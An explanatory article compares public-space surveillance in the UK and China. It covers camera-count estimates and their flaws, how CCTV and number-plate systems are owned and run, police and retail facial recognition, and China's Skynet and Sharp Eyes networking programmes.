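# Public-space surveillance in the UK and China: cameras, facial recognition, law and social effects

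## Basic terms and camera counts

Public-space surveillance is the use of cameras, and increasingly software, to observe people and vehicles in places open to everyone. Most of the cameras belong to closed-circuit television (CCTV) systems, which send their pictures only to a limited set of viewers or recorders.

Britain and China are the usual reference cases. London Underground installed five black-and-white cameras at Holborn station in 1961, according to *CCTV in London* (2002) by the criminologists Michael McCahill and Clive Norris. In 2004, Norris told The Independent that the British were "the most-watched nation in the world". China began building a nationwide system only in 2005, according to NPR's *In China, Beware* (2013). By 2020 it had over half of the world's surveillance cameras, as McGregor reported in *The world's largest surveillance system is growing—and so is the backlash*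 (2020). People often compare the two countries to see how much the political system matters, because Britain installed its cameras under elected governments and China under a single ruling party.

Public space here means any place the public may enter, whoever owns it. The *CCTV Workshop Summary Report* from BSI, the British national standards body, lists streets, stations, car parks, housing estates, shopping centres and public transport, and many of those places are privately owned. For *CCTV Beyond Penal Modernism* (2006), Norris and McCahill studied "publicly accessible spaces" that included a street system, a railway station and two shopping malls. In *Private CCTV systems outnumber government cameras 70 to 1*, Caton reports some unclear cases raised by the British Security Industry Association (BSIA), the trade body for private security firms. A camera on a pole in the high street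 is surely public, but it is harder to classify one in the entrance corridor of a school, or one that covers the goods in a shop and also a strip of pavement through the window. Anyone who counts cameras has to decide how to treat such cases, and different decisions change the total by millions.

### What a camera system can do

People often use the word "surveillance" to mean any of four capabilities. Watching means someone sees live pictures. Recording means the system keeps them. Identifying means attaching a name to a person in the picture, and tracking means following a person from one camera to the next.

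A camera in a shop may well feed a monitor that nobody is watching. McCahill and Norris surveyed 211 premises on and around two shopping streets in Putney, south-west London, and got details of about sixty camera systems. In 13 of 62 cases, staff did not routinely look at the monitor. In most of the others they looked "irregularly", between other tasks, and only five systems had someone watching round the clock. Six further premises had dummy cameras.

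Recording was far more common, with 58 of 63 systems taping their pictures. So if a thief takes the woman's purse in the pharmacy, the shop probably has footage of a theft that nobody saw, but the footage alone does not reveal the thief's name.

A council camera on the square outside sends its pictures to a control room. The Police Foundation (2017) describes one under the Trocadero Centre in London's West End, where staff check a wall of 120 monitors day and night and keep all footage for 31 days. An operator there may well watch the woman as well as record her. But Wandsworth, the borough that includes Putney, had trouble finding control room staff in the 1990s, and much of the time its tapes ran with no one watching the screens.

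A constable can identify the woman by recognising her, and software can do so by finding her face among stored photographs. Police can track a person without knowing their name. The *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2025), from the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, gives the example of police searching hundreds of hours of high-street footage for a jacket of a certain colour and style to work out the route of a person wanted for a violent offence. Conversely, a camera at a ticket gate could identify the woman but lose sight of her ten seconds later. Police in the Chinese city of Chongqing did both in 2012, using a series of cameras to identify a serial killer, analyse his habits and trace his movements, according to NPR. In Putney in 2002, only two of 62 systems could send pictures to anyone outside the premises, so an officer tracking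 the woman down the high street would have had to go from shop to shop asking for tapes.

### Number plates and faces

Automatic number plate recognition (ANPR) identifies and tracks vehicles. A camera photographs each passing plate, and software reads the registration and checks it against a list of vehicles that the police or another authority want to find. The City of London police started such a system in February 1997, with a capacity of 300,000 vehicles an hour. British cameras now send about 60 million reads a day to national databases, which hold them for twelve months, according to *Watching You, Funded by You*, a survey by Comparitech, a website that reviews privacy and security software. The databases also hold reads of vehicles that were not on a list, so police can later reconstruct their journeys.

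Facial recognition software turns an image of a face into a list of numbers called a face template. It compares this template with others and reports a possible match when the similarity score passes a set threshold. The Home Office distinguishes three police uses, and its figures are for December 2025.

Live facial recognition (LFR) software compares the faces of people walking past a video camera with a watchlist, a set of images of people the police want to find. If there is no match, the system deletes the passer-by's image immediately. If there is a possible match, an officer decides whether to approach the person. Ten police forces in England and Wales have used LFR.

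In retrospective facial recognition, an investigator working after an event takes a face from CCTV or mobile-phone footage and searches for it among custody images, which are photographs of people the police have arrested. Police forces make over 25,000 such searches a month on the Police National Database, and some also have their own local systems.

Operator-initiated facial recognition is a mobile app that lets an officer on the street check someone's identity against custody images without taking that person into custody. Only two police forces had it.

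LFR checks the face of the woman in the town centre whether or not she has done anything, but only where the police have set up a camera for the purpose. A retrospective search can use footage from any camera, including the pharmacy's, if the picture is good enough. A simple shop recorder can therefore help to identify somebody weeks later through a database that the shopkeeper has never seen.

### How many cameras Britain has

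British owners do not have to notify anyone when they install a camera, so every national total is an estimate. The best-known estimate, 4,285,000 cameras, is extrapolated from a sample of premises in Putney. McCahill and Norris found working CCTV in 86 of the 211 premises, or 41 per cent, and an average of 4.1 cameras in the sixty premises for which they had a number. London then had 251,000 businesses registered for value-added tax, and applying the Putney figures to them gave 102,910 systems and 421,931 cameras. McCahill and Norris added an allowance for streets, transport, hospitals and schools to reach what they called a "guesstimate" of 500,000 cameras for London, or about one for every 14 of the city's 7.2 million residents. Applying the same ratio to a national population of almost 60 million gives the national estimate.

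Politicians and newspapers repeated the figure for years, usually without the word "guesstimate". Channel 4's *FactCheck* (2008) found that the 41 per cent combined two streets with very different rates, since 49 per cent of premises on Putney High Street had CCTV and 34 per cent on Upper Richmond Road. London would have more than half a million business cameras at the Putney High Street rate and about 350,000 at the Upper Richmond Road rate. The sample also consisted largely of shops, pubs and restaurants, which made up perhaps a quarter of registered businesses nationally. Extending the London estimate to the whole country also assumes that cameras are as common in a Welsh village as in a London suburb.

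Graeme Gerrard, deputy chief constable of Cheshire, made that last complaint and offered a replacement, which he explained in IFSEC Insider's *ACPO CCTV lead challenges misconceptions over surveillance* (2011; ACPO was the Association of Chief Police Officers). His force wanted to map cameras for use in investigations, so community support officers visited businesses across the county to ask what they had. They found 9,766 cameras with at least a fleeting view of space open to the public. Gerrard and a colleague, Richard Thompson, then selected the most fully mapped wards, in proportions meant to match Britain's mix of town and country, and got 2.805 cameras per 100 people, or 1.7 million nationally. They added about 33,000 council street cameras and, according to Security Buyer, an estimated 115,000 on public transport, for a total of 1.85 million.

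The Cheshire estimate is better evidence than the Putney one because it draws on a survey across a whole county, but it depends heavily on the choice of wards. The full Cheshire count of 9,766 cameras among 1,006,100 people is slightly under one per 100 people, which would scale up to only about 590,000 cameras for the country. Gerrard and Thompson presumably preferred the well-mapped wards because the county's mapping was unfinished. But if officers had started with the busiest places, 1.85 million is too high.

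Gerrard also tested the claim that the average Briton appears on 300 cameras a day. Norris and Gary Armstrong had based that number on a fictional journey through London. People making their real journeys in Cheshire passed between 42 and 101 cameras, with a mean of 68.

The BSIA's 2013 estimate was much broader. Its report covered over 200 sectors of the economy, including sewage works, according to Security Today's *Just how many CCTV cameras are there in the UK?*, and used the number of properties and their floor area. IFSEC Global's *UK CCTV* (2013) gives the low, middle and high estimates as 4,059,000, 4,895,000 and 5,935,000, the last of which the BSIA thought "very unlikely". The high estimate nevertheless became the commonly quoted one. A government blog post, *Proportionate surveillance* (2017), said the research suggested around 6 million. When the BSIA put the total at 21.1 million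 in 2022, Moore, in *BSIA’s Bigger Picture report underlines growing use of video surveillance* (2022), also compared it with six million for 2013. The full 2022 report is available to BSIA members, which makes the new total hard for outsiders to check.

The most credible recent count covers only public bodies. Comparitech sent freedom of information requests to all 380 British councils and 45 police forces, and *Breaking Down UK Surveillance Levels* (Alger, June 2026) reports the results. Among the 356 councils that replied, the rate was 1.9 cameras per 1,000 people in England, 2.4 in Wales, 2.5 in Northern Ireland and 3.6 in Scotland. Those rates imply very roughly 140,000 council cameras in all, many of them on housing estates. About three-quarters of police forces replied, reporting some 130,000 cameras between them, but that total includes cameras worn by officers and cameras inside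 police stations. London's Metropolitan Police, for example, reported 31,077 cameras, of which 26,500 were on officers' uniforms and 4,000 were inside police stations, leaving fewer than 600 of any other kind.

### How many cameras China has

The Chinese figures come mostly from market researchers. In January 2013 NPR said that the government had installed more than 20 million cameras in recent years. Bo Zhang, an analyst at IMS Research, estimated that about 30 million were operating in the country, one for every 43 citizens, and expected sales to grow by 20 per cent a year.

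Four years later, estimates were much higher. IHS Markit, a market-research company, estimated that China had 176 million cameras in 2016 and forecast 626 million by 2020, as Hersey reported in *China to have 626 million surveillance cameras within 3 years* (2017). *Both China and U.S. see rise in video surveillance cameras* gives a later series from the same company, with 210 million cameras for 2015, already more than the 176 million it had earlier estimated for 2016, then 349 million for 2018 and a forecast of 567 million for 2021. Growth alone cannot explain the gap between Zhang's estimate and this later series. Even if all 30 million of his cameras had been installed in a single year and sales had then risen by 20 per cent annually, the total would have reached only about 160 million by the end of 2015. The later figures must cover more kinds of camera, come from a different method,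 or both.

According to IHS Markit's *Video Surveillance Installed Base Report* (2019), the company has tracked annual camera shipments since 2004 and divides the installed base among 17 end-user markets. Its camera counts are therefore estimates based on sales, and they include cameras in shops, offices and other private premises as well as those used by the police.

The forecast of 626 million cameras in China was doubtful from the start. IPVM's *Number Of Video Cameras Sold + Hikvision Manufactured Number* reports that it required China to add 450 million cameras in four years, about 112 million a year, while IHS expected the whole world to buy 98 million in 2017. Security Magazine's *What are the world’s most heavily surveilled cities* shows that by 2019 the projected date had moved to 2022, but the forecast had already appeared in headlines as the current count.

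Two other estimates for China then began to circulate, 540 million and 700 million. Geographical attributes the first to IHS Markit. It looks like the product of two figures in Security Today's *Study* (2019), a forecast of one billion cameras worldwide by 2021 and a Chinese share of 54 per cent. The origin of 700 million is harder to find. It was in the press by March 2023, when Sharma used it in *Big Brother is watching* (2023), and has since spread mainly through Comparitech's *The world’s most surveilled cities*, a ranking last updated in 2025. Comparitech starts from the same IHS figure of one billion and says that 700 million of those cameras are in China, which would be a share of 70 per cent. It also assigns them all to Skynet, the Chinese police programme of networked urban cameras. That cannot be right if the billion includes cameras on private premises, and Worldcrunch puts government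 purchases at only 60 per cent of the Chinese market.

The city figures are even less reliable, because Comparitech calculates them from the national one. It divides 700 million cameras by the national population to get 494 per 1,000 people, then multiplies that rate by each city's population. This gives Shanghai 15,065,778 cameras, whereas Comparitech's 2019 ranking gave it 2.9 million. The calculated totals now circulate on social media as if someone had counted the cameras, and Chinascope's *China's Surveillance State* repeats 15.06 million for Shanghai and 11.16 million for Beijing. China seems to have no equivalent of the British freedom of information survey, and in June 2026 Walsroder Zeitung's *700 Millionen Kameras in China* still gave the old figure of 700 million. The evidence reasonably supports a national total of several hundred million, but nothing more exact.

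### Why the totals mislead

Comparitech's ranking puts Chinese cities at 494 cameras per 1,000 people and London at 13.4, a ratio of about 37 to one. But the London figure covers mainly public cameras, while the Chinese figure covers all cameras. For all cameras in each country, the BSIA's estimate of 21.1 million in Britain and IHS Markit's forecast of 567 million in China work out to roughly 310 and 400 per 1,000 people around 2021. The two estimates use different methods, so the comparison is rough, but it puts Britain's density at more than three-quarters of China's. IHS Markit's 2018 figures put the United States even closer to China, with one camera for every 4.6 people against one for every 4.1.

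Most British surveillance cameras are private. The BSIA estimated in 2013 that they might outnumber police and council cameras by 70 to one, and Pauline Norstrom of the BSIA told Caton that "day to day, these cameras are not available to the government". The police ask for footage after a serious crime. Cheshire's map sped up these requests by showing officers where the cameras were and how long each owner kept footage, but it did not let anyone search the footage from a police station.

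China's cameras have become more connected as well as more numerous. Zhang told NPR in 2013 that the government had not yet connected its separate networks and that facial recognition worked poorly on the street. AP's *From beaches to ski slopes, photos show how cameras keep watch* reports that by 2025, Skynet and a later programme called Sharp Eyes had helped to spread cameras from city squares to remote country roads, and policing systems linked them so that the authorities could track "virtually anyone in the country". That may overstate how well the links work in any given town. National totals still count a camera in such a system the same as one that records to a machine under a pharmacy counter in Putney.

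## How Britain's cameras are owned and run

British street surveillance developed without a national plan. Police forces experimented with cameras, councils installed most of the permanent street schemes, and the Home Office paid much of the cost but did not own the equipment. The police therefore still depend on other people's cameras for most of what they see, though they use their own to read number plates and, increasingly, to scan faces.

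### From police experiments to town-centre schemes

In 1960 the Metropolitan Police (the Met) put up two temporary cameras in Trafalgar Square to watch the crowds during a state visit by the Thai royal family. In 1964 Liverpool's police tried hidden cameras in the city centre. By 1969, according to the historian Chris Williams, fourteen forces were using CCTV, but they had only 67 cameras between them and only four had video recorders. In the other ten forces, a camera was useful only while an officer was watching it.

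Bournemouth, a south-coast resort, installed the first large permanent camera scheme along its seafront in 1985. The town regularly hosted party conferences, and the IRA had bombed the Conservative conference in Brighton the previous October. Few other towns followed in the 1980s.

In February 1993 two ten-year-old boys led two-year-old James Bulger out of a shopping centre in Bootle, near Liverpool, and killed him. The centre's cameras had recorded them leaving, and television news showed the blurred pictures repeatedly. The cameras had not protected the child, and the pictures were too poor for the police to identify the boys, although a woman who saw the pictures on television recognised one of the boys. But the case persuaded many people that every town centre ought to have cameras, and ministers soon offered money for them.

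From 1994 to the late 1990s, the Home Office awarded £38.5 million to 585 CCTV schemes through a competition open to councils and their local partners. A second programme, from 1999 to 2003, provided £170 million for some 680 more. In the mid-1990s, CCTV accounted for more than three-quarters of the Home Office's spending on crime prevention. In a 2009 report on surveillance, the House of Lords Constitution Committee cited an estimate that £500 million of public money was spent on CCTV in the decade to 2006. The two grant programmes totalled £208.5 million, so councils and other public bodies must have provided much of the rest. The grants went mainly on equipment, and councils had to pay for operators' wages and repairs for as long as the cameras stayed up.

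### Owners and control rooms

Councils still run most of the cameras that overlook streets and squares, as well as many on housing estates and in car parks. Transport for London, Network Rail and the bus and train companies have their own on platforms, in ticket halls and inside vehicles. Shops, offices and pubs own far more cameras than councils or transport operators do, and households have added video doorbells, many of which film the pavement as well as the doorstep. The police own few fixed street cameras, and the Met has fewer than 600.

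Suppose the thief who took the woman's purse in the pharmacy runs out into the square. In many towns the pharmacist can call the council control room on a radio shared by local shops. The operator points the nearest camera at the thief, zooms in and follows the thief along the street, switching from one camera to the next. Many control rooms also have a police radio, so the operator can describe the thief's clothes and direction to nearby officers. Some can also send live video to a dispatcher in the police control room, but officers on foot usually have only the spoken description.

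If the thief goes into the railway station, the operator will probably lose sight of them, because another organisation owns the cameras there. Somebody then has to contact the station's control room and start the search again.

Most of what camera operators watch never leads to a police response. Norris and Armstrong spent almost 600 hours in three control rooms in the 1990s and recorded nearly 900 occasions on which operators singled out a person or group to watch. The police sent officers in 45 of those cases and made arrests in 12. Operators could not send officers themselves, and a dispatcher with other calls waiting did not have to act on their reports.

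After the thief has gone, an investigating officer asks the council for footage from particular cameras and times. The officer must ask before the system records over it, commonly after about a month. Council staff find the footage, export a copy and log who received it, so that a court can later be satisfied that nobody has altered it. The officer makes separate requests to the pharmacy and to any householder with a doorbell camera on the thief's route. Until the 2010s, officers usually had to collect a tape or disc from the owner. Many forces now send a web link for uploading the file, but the owner must still find the footage and agree to send it, unless the police use a legal power to obtain it.

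### Cuts to council schemes

British councils have no legal duty to run CCTV, and when central government cut their funding after 2010, many tried to save money on their control rooms. Using figures requested from councils, the campaign group Big Brother Watch counted about 51,600 council cameras and £515 million of spending over four years in its 2012 report. In its 2016 follow-up, it counted about 45,300 cameras and £277 million over three years. Annual spending therefore fell from about £129 million to £92 million, or a little over a quarter, while the number of cameras fell by an eighth. The group described the fall in spending as almost half, but that compares a four-year total with a three-year one.

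Spending fell faster than the number of cameras because councils could keep their cameras and save money by employing fewer people to watch them, merging control rooms with neighbouring councils, or delaying replacements. In Dyfed-Powys, a largely rural police area in Wales, the elected police commissioner stopped paying for live monitoring of town cameras. His successor won the 2016 election after promising to bring it back, and the police then installed a new system that their own staff monitor from headquarters.

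Westminster City Council, which covers London's West End, voted in 2016 to close its street-camera network because it did not want to pay to run and upgrade it. Ten years later, the council was talking of "enhancing its new CCTV networks" with AI, in a statement in the Metropolitan Police's *Met Commissioner to announce plans to introduce LFR into crime hotspots*.

### Number plates: a national system

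Police forces, and some councils and road operators, own Britain's automatic number plate recognition (ANPR) cameras, but the cameras' records go to a central database that officers around the country can search. An officer in Cheshire can look up where a car was recorded last Tuesday without asking the owner of each camera it passed.

Official reports at the end of the 2010s gave about 11,000 cameras and up to 50 million number-plate reads a day. Each camera could therefore average up to about 4,500 reads a day, because most of them stand on busy roads. In 2018 the police cut the time they keep reads from two years to the present twelve months. At today's rate of about 60 million reads a day, the store would hold around 22 billion.

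Police can also use data from cameras installed for other purposes. Transport for London photographs number plates to enforce the congestion charge, a fee for driving in central London, and gives the Met access to the data. Such sharing also carries security risks. In 2020 journalists found that anyone could view about 8.6 million records of vehicle journeys from a Sheffield City Council system online without a password.

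### Facial recognition vans

Police first tried live facial recognition (LFR) in London in 2016 and in south Wales in 2017. It remained fairly rare for several years. Liberty Investigates' *Live facial recognition cameras may become ‘commonplace’ as police use soars* reports 63 van deployments in 2023 and at least 256 in 2024, when the cameras scanned nearly 4.7 million faces.

A facial recognition van carries both the cameras and the computers that compare faces, so a police force can park it in a shopping street for a few hours and then move it elsewhere. According to City AM's *Facial recognition vans rolled out across England in crime crackdown*, the Home Office announced in August 2025 that seven English forces would share ten vans: Greater Manchester, West Yorkshire, Bedfordshire, Surrey, Sussex, Thames Valley and Hampshire. In January 2026 the Home Office promised 40 more.

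Official statements and outside counts give different totals for the enlarged van fleet. Statewatch's *England*, a June 2026 survey by a civil liberties organisation, adds ten vans and 40 more to get 50, enough for each of the 43 regional forces in England and Wales to have one. But Science & Technology in Policing's *Launch of PoliceAI* (2026) describes the 40 as "tripling current capacity", and the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) also describes an £11 million investment to triple the number. Forty extra vans would triple a fleet of 20 to 60. Statewatch's total seems to leave out vans that forces such as the Met and South Wales already had. In June it was still unclear which forces would get the new vans, or when.

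The use of LFR has spread faster than the vans, and a force can start using it before owning any equipment. The Home Office counted ten forces with LFR in December 2025, while POST, Parliament's science and technology office, gave 13 in March 2026. By June, Statewatch listed 14, including Cambridgeshire, which had borrowed equipment from Bedfordshire for use in Peterborough. Avon and Somerset Police (2026) announced in November that they would start using LFR in Bath on 25 November, with equipment and advice from South Wales.

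The British Transport Police, who cover the railways and are not one of the 43 regional forces, have been running their own LFR trial at mainline stations. They extended it to the London Underground in August 2026, beginning at Victoria (British Transport Police, *BTP expands Live Facial Recognition (LFR) trial into London Underground stations*). POST says the Home Office's immigration officers plan to use LFR more widely at ports.

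### Fixed cameras in Croydon and the West End

In October 2025 the Met fixed LFR cameras to lamp posts and other street furniture at the northern and southern ends of the high street in Croydon, south London. Computer Weekly's *Met claims success for permanent facial recognition in Croydon* puts the number at 15. Staff watch the feeds remotely, so the vans can be used elsewhere, and officers in the street stop people after an alert. The Met switches the cameras on only when those officers are there. The pilot ended in March 2026, after 24 operations and 173 arrests.

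In January, the Metropolitan Police's *100 arrests following new Live Facial Recognition pilot in Croydon* stated that there were "currently no plans to extend the pilot to other areas". When the pilot ended, the force decided to keep using the Croydon cameras, according to its *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot*. By late June, it planned to have static cameras in the West End and Soho by December and to speed up installation across London from 2027.

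The expansion includes Oxford Street, the West End's main shopping street, where cameras are due in December 2026, according to Crow's Nest's *Met Police deploys live facial recognition* (2026), a digest of surveillance news. Big Brother Watch (2026) objected that they would make the street "a permanent digital police line-up". The Met calls its West End cameras static rather than permanent, because it can move them when crime patterns change. That is a fair description of the hardware, but operations are much easier to mount with a camera that stays on a lamp post than with one that needs a van, and Croydon's cameras have already outlasted their pilot.

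Local businesses may help to pay. New West End Company, which represents them, said in June that it was exploring funding with the Met and others. It is already spending £23 million on security over five years. If it contributes, private money will help fund a police system that checks passers-by against a watchlist, whereas the town-centre schemes of the 1990s relied heavily on Home Office grants.

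### Phones and photograph databases

Facial recognition on officers' phones has spread with less publicity. The Home Office counted two forces using it at the end of 2025, South Wales and Gwent, whose officers use an app called iPatrol. The count seems to have missed Merseyside. *Police expand use of facial recognition apps* (Wilding and Dathan, 2026) reports that Merseyside Police had put the software on 125 officers' phones in one area in November 2025. It also reports plans in Thames Valley and West Yorkshire to offer facial recognition through Pronto, a policing app made by Motorola, which says more than half of British forces use it. Adding a function to an app that officers already carry is far easier than buying a van.

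The Met's own trial became public in stages. The Mayor of London confirmed it in February 2026 after repeated questions from Zoë Garbett, a Green member of the London Assembly, according to the Assembly's *Mayor forced to reveal handheld live facial recognition trial* (2026). In May, however, Wilding and Dathan described the Met as still planning to test the technology. Big Brother Watch reported that the force announced in November that 100 officers were using it on the street. Privacy International (2026), another campaign group, says the trial will last six months.

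West Midlands Police instead search with stills from officers' body-worn cameras "in real time". Their ethics committee has also discussed drones and live-streamed body-camera footage, but so far these are only discussions. The Met alone has 26,500 body-worn cameras. If forces connected even a small share of such cameras to matching software, they would add far more facial recognition cameras than 40 vans will.

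Retrospective searching is the oldest police use of facial recognition. The Police National Database now holds more than 16.5 million facial records, and each search returns a list of the most similar images. An operator checks them and passes any likely match to the investigating officer. POST reports 252,798 searches in 2024, or about 21,000 a month, and the monthly total had passed 25,000 by the end of 2025. Forces have also searched the passport database, which has images of over 45 million people, most of whom the police have presumably never arrested.

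The Home Office is developing a national facial matching service. According to a report it published in February 2026, the service could support searches from officers' phones. The Home Office told Wilding and Dathan that it had no plans to introduce phone searches nationally and that each force would decide for itself. It expects forces to be able to adopt a new algorithm for retrospective searches from 2027.

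All the live systems described here are in England and Wales. Police Scotland and the Police Service of Northern Ireland use only retrospective searches, according to POST. The Home Office's van programme does not cover them because most policing is devolved, and Scotland has its own statutory code for police use of images. Scotland may still adopt live systems. *Commissioner welcomes plan for strengthened legal framework around Live Facial Recognition* records the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's support for using LFR there, primarily against violence towards women and children.

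### Shops with their own watchlists

Most shop systems only record, but some retailers now run live facial recognition. The best-known supplier is Facewatch, which the owner of a London wine bar founded in 2010. Staff at a subscribing shop can submit a report with a picture of anyone they believe has stolen from them or threatened them. If that person comes back, or enters another subscribing shop within the area where Facewatch shares the record, the software alerts the staff there. They may ask the person to leave or just watch them. Southern Co-op and Sports Direct have used the system, and Sainsbury's began a trial in two stores in September 2025.

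These watchlists are separate from the police ones. A shop can add someone who has not been convicted of a crime or interviewed by the police. Facewatch alerts do not normally go to the police, and the company's list does not draw on police custody images.

Police and private owners have nevertheless shared pictures directly. Between 2016 and 2018 the Met gave images of seven people to the company that ran facial recognition on the King's Cross estate, a privately owned development around one of London's main stations. The public learned of the cameras only in 2019.

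More often, shops send pictures to the police. Under a national plan that police chiefs and retailers agreed in 2023, shops submit footage of a theft and a clear image of the suspect, and officers check the face against the Police National Database where they can. The Home Office said in November 2026 that it would write a separate legal code for shops and other businesses that use facial recognition against crime.

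## How China connects its cameras to police systems

For more than twenty years, Chinese police have been trying to connect cameras, whoever owns them, to networks that let officers view footage from their desks and check it against national records. They have pursued this through a series of overlapping programmes, which local governments carried out at different speeds and often with different equipment. In Britain, police usually have to ask a camera's owner for footage.

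### Golden Shield, Safe Cities, Skynet and Sharp Eyes

The dates of the camera programmes below come from *The Surveillance Bureaucracy* by ChinaFile, an online magazine of the Asia Society in New York.

| Programme | Start | Led by | Purpose | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Golden Shield | Planned from 1998, built from 2003 | Ministry of Public Security, which directs the national police | Digitise police records and make them searchable from elsewhere | Whole country |
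| Safe Cities | 2003 | Ministry of Public Security | Video for policing and city management | Cities |
| Skynet | 2005 | Ministry of Public Security | Round-the-clock video of main streets, schools and business centres | Cities |
| Sharp Eyes | 2015 | Nine state and Party bodies | Fill gaps in coverage and connect existing cameras | Mainly villages and small towns, with links to city networks |

Software can match the same face on two street corners, but it needs personal records to identify the person, and China's Golden Shield project supplies them. Much of the project consisted of turning police files into databases of identity numbers, registered addresses, vehicles and fugitives, although people abroad often use the name to mean internet censorship. *Behind the Golden Shield* (Schwarck, 2017) describes the project as an attempt to link surveillance equipment across the country with the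 personal information in public records.

Safe Cities started with pilots in Beijing, Jinan, Hangzhou and Suzhou, according to the trade magazine asmag. Skynet grew out of Safe Cities, and ChinaFile puts it at 20 million cameras in 16 provinces and cities. In 2015, Beijing's police announced that Skynet covered the entire capital (*Beijing Entirely Covered by 'Sky Net' Video Surveillance System*, Security Sales & Integration, 2015). From 2012, another programme, Smart Cities, added sensors and traffic data.

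Local officials did not keep these programmes separate. Orders that mention Skynet are for much the same equipment as orders that mention Sharp Eyes, and some orders mention two programmes. One camera can count towards both, which is another reason to distrust any national figure for "Skynet cameras".

The Sharp Eyes programme extended camera surveillance to the countryside, beginning in Pingyi County in Shandong province. The local government started installing cameras there in 2013 and had more than 28,500 by 2016. Even the smallest villages had at least six, according to state media reports cited in *China's "Sharp Eyes" Program Aims To Surveil 100% Of Public Space* (Gershgorn, 2021). Residents could watch live footage through special television boxes and press a button to call the police. China Digital Times' *Sharper Eyes* traces the programme's name to the slogan "the people have sharp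 eyes", which the Communist Party used heavily during the Cultural Revolution, when people had incentives to inform on their neighbours.

### The 2015 guideline

In May 2015 the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, and eight other state and Party bodies issued the guideline on which Sharp Eyes is based. Their stated aims were to fight crime, improve traffic and strengthen "social management". The commission also called the camera network an important measure for national security and social stability, according to SHINE's *China to install video cameras in key public areas*.

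The guideline dealt with connecting cameras as much as with adding new ones. Its drafters complained of "inadequate overall planning" and "unstandardized networking and sharing". By 2020, they wanted cameras to cover every key public area and all video systems in those areas to be networked. Local governments also had to keep most cameras working around the clock, according to Xinhua's *China to fully cover key public areas with video surveillance by 2020* (2015).

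China's target is camera coverage of 100 per cent of "key" public space, but headlines leave out the word "key". Local officials had to decide what coverage meant. Shishan, a town in Guangdong province, defined full coverage as 100 cameras per square kilometre, according to ChinaFile's *Cameras and Software*. It was aiming for 30 per cent, or about 9,900 cameras across its 330.6 square kilometres. By that measure, Chicago was half covered in 2018, with 50 government cameras per square kilometre. A town with a lower standard could report full coverage with far fewer cameras, so an official announcement that China had met the target would give little indication of how many cameras people walk past.

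### From a street camera to a police record

Suppose the thief takes the purse from a pharmacy in a Chinese city, and the surveillance system works as its planners intended. A street camera records the thief leaving. It is probably a networked camera with a resolution of two to four megapixels, the most common type.

Cameras send video over a private network, often on lines rented from a telecoms company, to a local platform. The platform consists of servers and software that store footage and let users view any camera on the system. In a tender from the Shantou government in Guangdong, facial recognition cameras send their pictures to a district governance centre, which keeps images for 30 days and other data for 90 days.

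Cameras owned by businesses, such as a pharmacy, may also be connected to police systems. In 2017 officials in Shawan, a county in Xinjiang, planned a platform to collect video from hotels, internet cafés, petrol stations, schools and street shops. ChinaFile found plans for similar platforms in Beijing and four provinces. A State Council regulation has governed video systems in public places since April 2025.

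Local platforms pass video up to higher-level ones. The Nanjing municipal video office's technical guidelines for sharing surveillance video (2018) describe a network with city, district, street or town, and community levels. Shawan planned platforms for townships, the county and the prefecture above it, while police in Gansu province wanted county, city and provincial officers to see the same information. An officer at headquarters could then view video from a camera in a distant township without telephoning anyone there. The police keep their internal network separate from the video network and the public internet, so the video has to pass through a security gateway to reach them.

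Software then compares the thief's face with photographs in a police database. A match gives the officer an identity number, and with it the person's registered address and vehicles. Many migrants live far from their registered address, so cities keep separate databases of where they live. Police can also combine faces with number plates. One county in Guangxi wanted its traffic cameras to save the driver's face separately from the picture of the car, which would help officers check whether the driver was the registered owner.

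If a person is on a watchlist, the system can send an alert before anyone starts a search. In 2019 a Party commission in Xiaoshan, a district of Hangzhou, bought a system that allows up to 999 lists, each with its own alarm threshold. Some lists contain "key persons", whom the police select for ongoing monitoring even if they do not suspect them of a crime. Some police forces also sought software that would use several pictures of the same person to draw their route on a map, whereas a British control-room operator follows a person by switching from camera to camera.

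### Common technical standards

Chinese governments buy cameras from Hikvision, Dahua, Uniview and other makers, whose equipment does not automatically work together. The national standard GB/T 28181, which dates from 2011 and was revised in 2016, sets common rules for sending video and controlling cameras in public-safety networks. According to Huawei promotional material, the Ministry of Public Security introduced a national plan in 2012 for police to pool and share video.

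Under the standard, each camera has a 20-digit code that begins with the digits for its administrative area. The camera registers with a local platform, which sends a list of its cameras to the platform above. When an officer at the higher level selects a camera, the request goes down to the local platform and the video comes back in a format that both platforms can read. The control messages use the same protocol as many internet phone calls.

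GB/T 28181 is formally a recommended standard, but government bodies can make it compulsory for their own systems. In 2016 the Shanghai Urban Management and Law Enforcement Bureau, whose officers deal with street vendors and illegal building, told every district to connect its fixed and vehicle-mounted cameras to one platform and use the standard to send the video live to the city.

One company's facial recognition software generally cannot use another's face templates, even when their systems can exchange video. GA/T 1400, a police standard from 2017, covers the exchange of face and vehicle images and of the descriptions that software extracts from them.

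### Grid staff

Police respond to alerts about crimes, but local governments also rely on neighbourhood workers under a system called grid management, which began with pilots in a few cities in the 2000s. Officials divide a neighbourhood into small units and pay staff to record who lives in each, listen to complaints and report anything unusual. A former mayor of Guangzhou said in 2016 that after a month, an administrator responsible for 200 families could roughly remember who was in the grid, and after six months could account for every family member.

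The 2015 guideline called for gradually linking the video network to local service-management platforms, which grid staff use to receive tasks and file reports. A camera operator who notices an unfamiliar visitor or a growing crowd could then send a grid worker who already knows the residents. Dahlia Peterson, a researcher at Georgetown University, told OneZero that under Sharp Eyes residents also watch footage from their own grid, and the municipality can combine the reports from each grid.

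Grid workers have good reason to respond quickly when a crowd gathers. Just Tech's *Under Watchful Eyes* describes a scoring system in which these neighbourhood surveillance workers lose one point for failing to record their daily patrols, and two to five for failing to settle complaints and prevent collective action.

### ChinaFile's study of procurement notices

Much of the detail about local systems comes from ChinaFile's *State of Surveillance* (2020). Jessica Batke and Mareike Ohlberg could not report from within China, so they collected 76,375 notices that government and Party bodies had posted on the official procurement website between June 2004 and May 2020. Each notice had to contain a surveillance term, such as "facial recognition camera", and the buyer had to be a police bureau or other body responsible for monitoring the public, or a body that oversaw one. About 7,000 notices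 came with supplementary documents, and several hundred explained at length why officials wanted the equipment.

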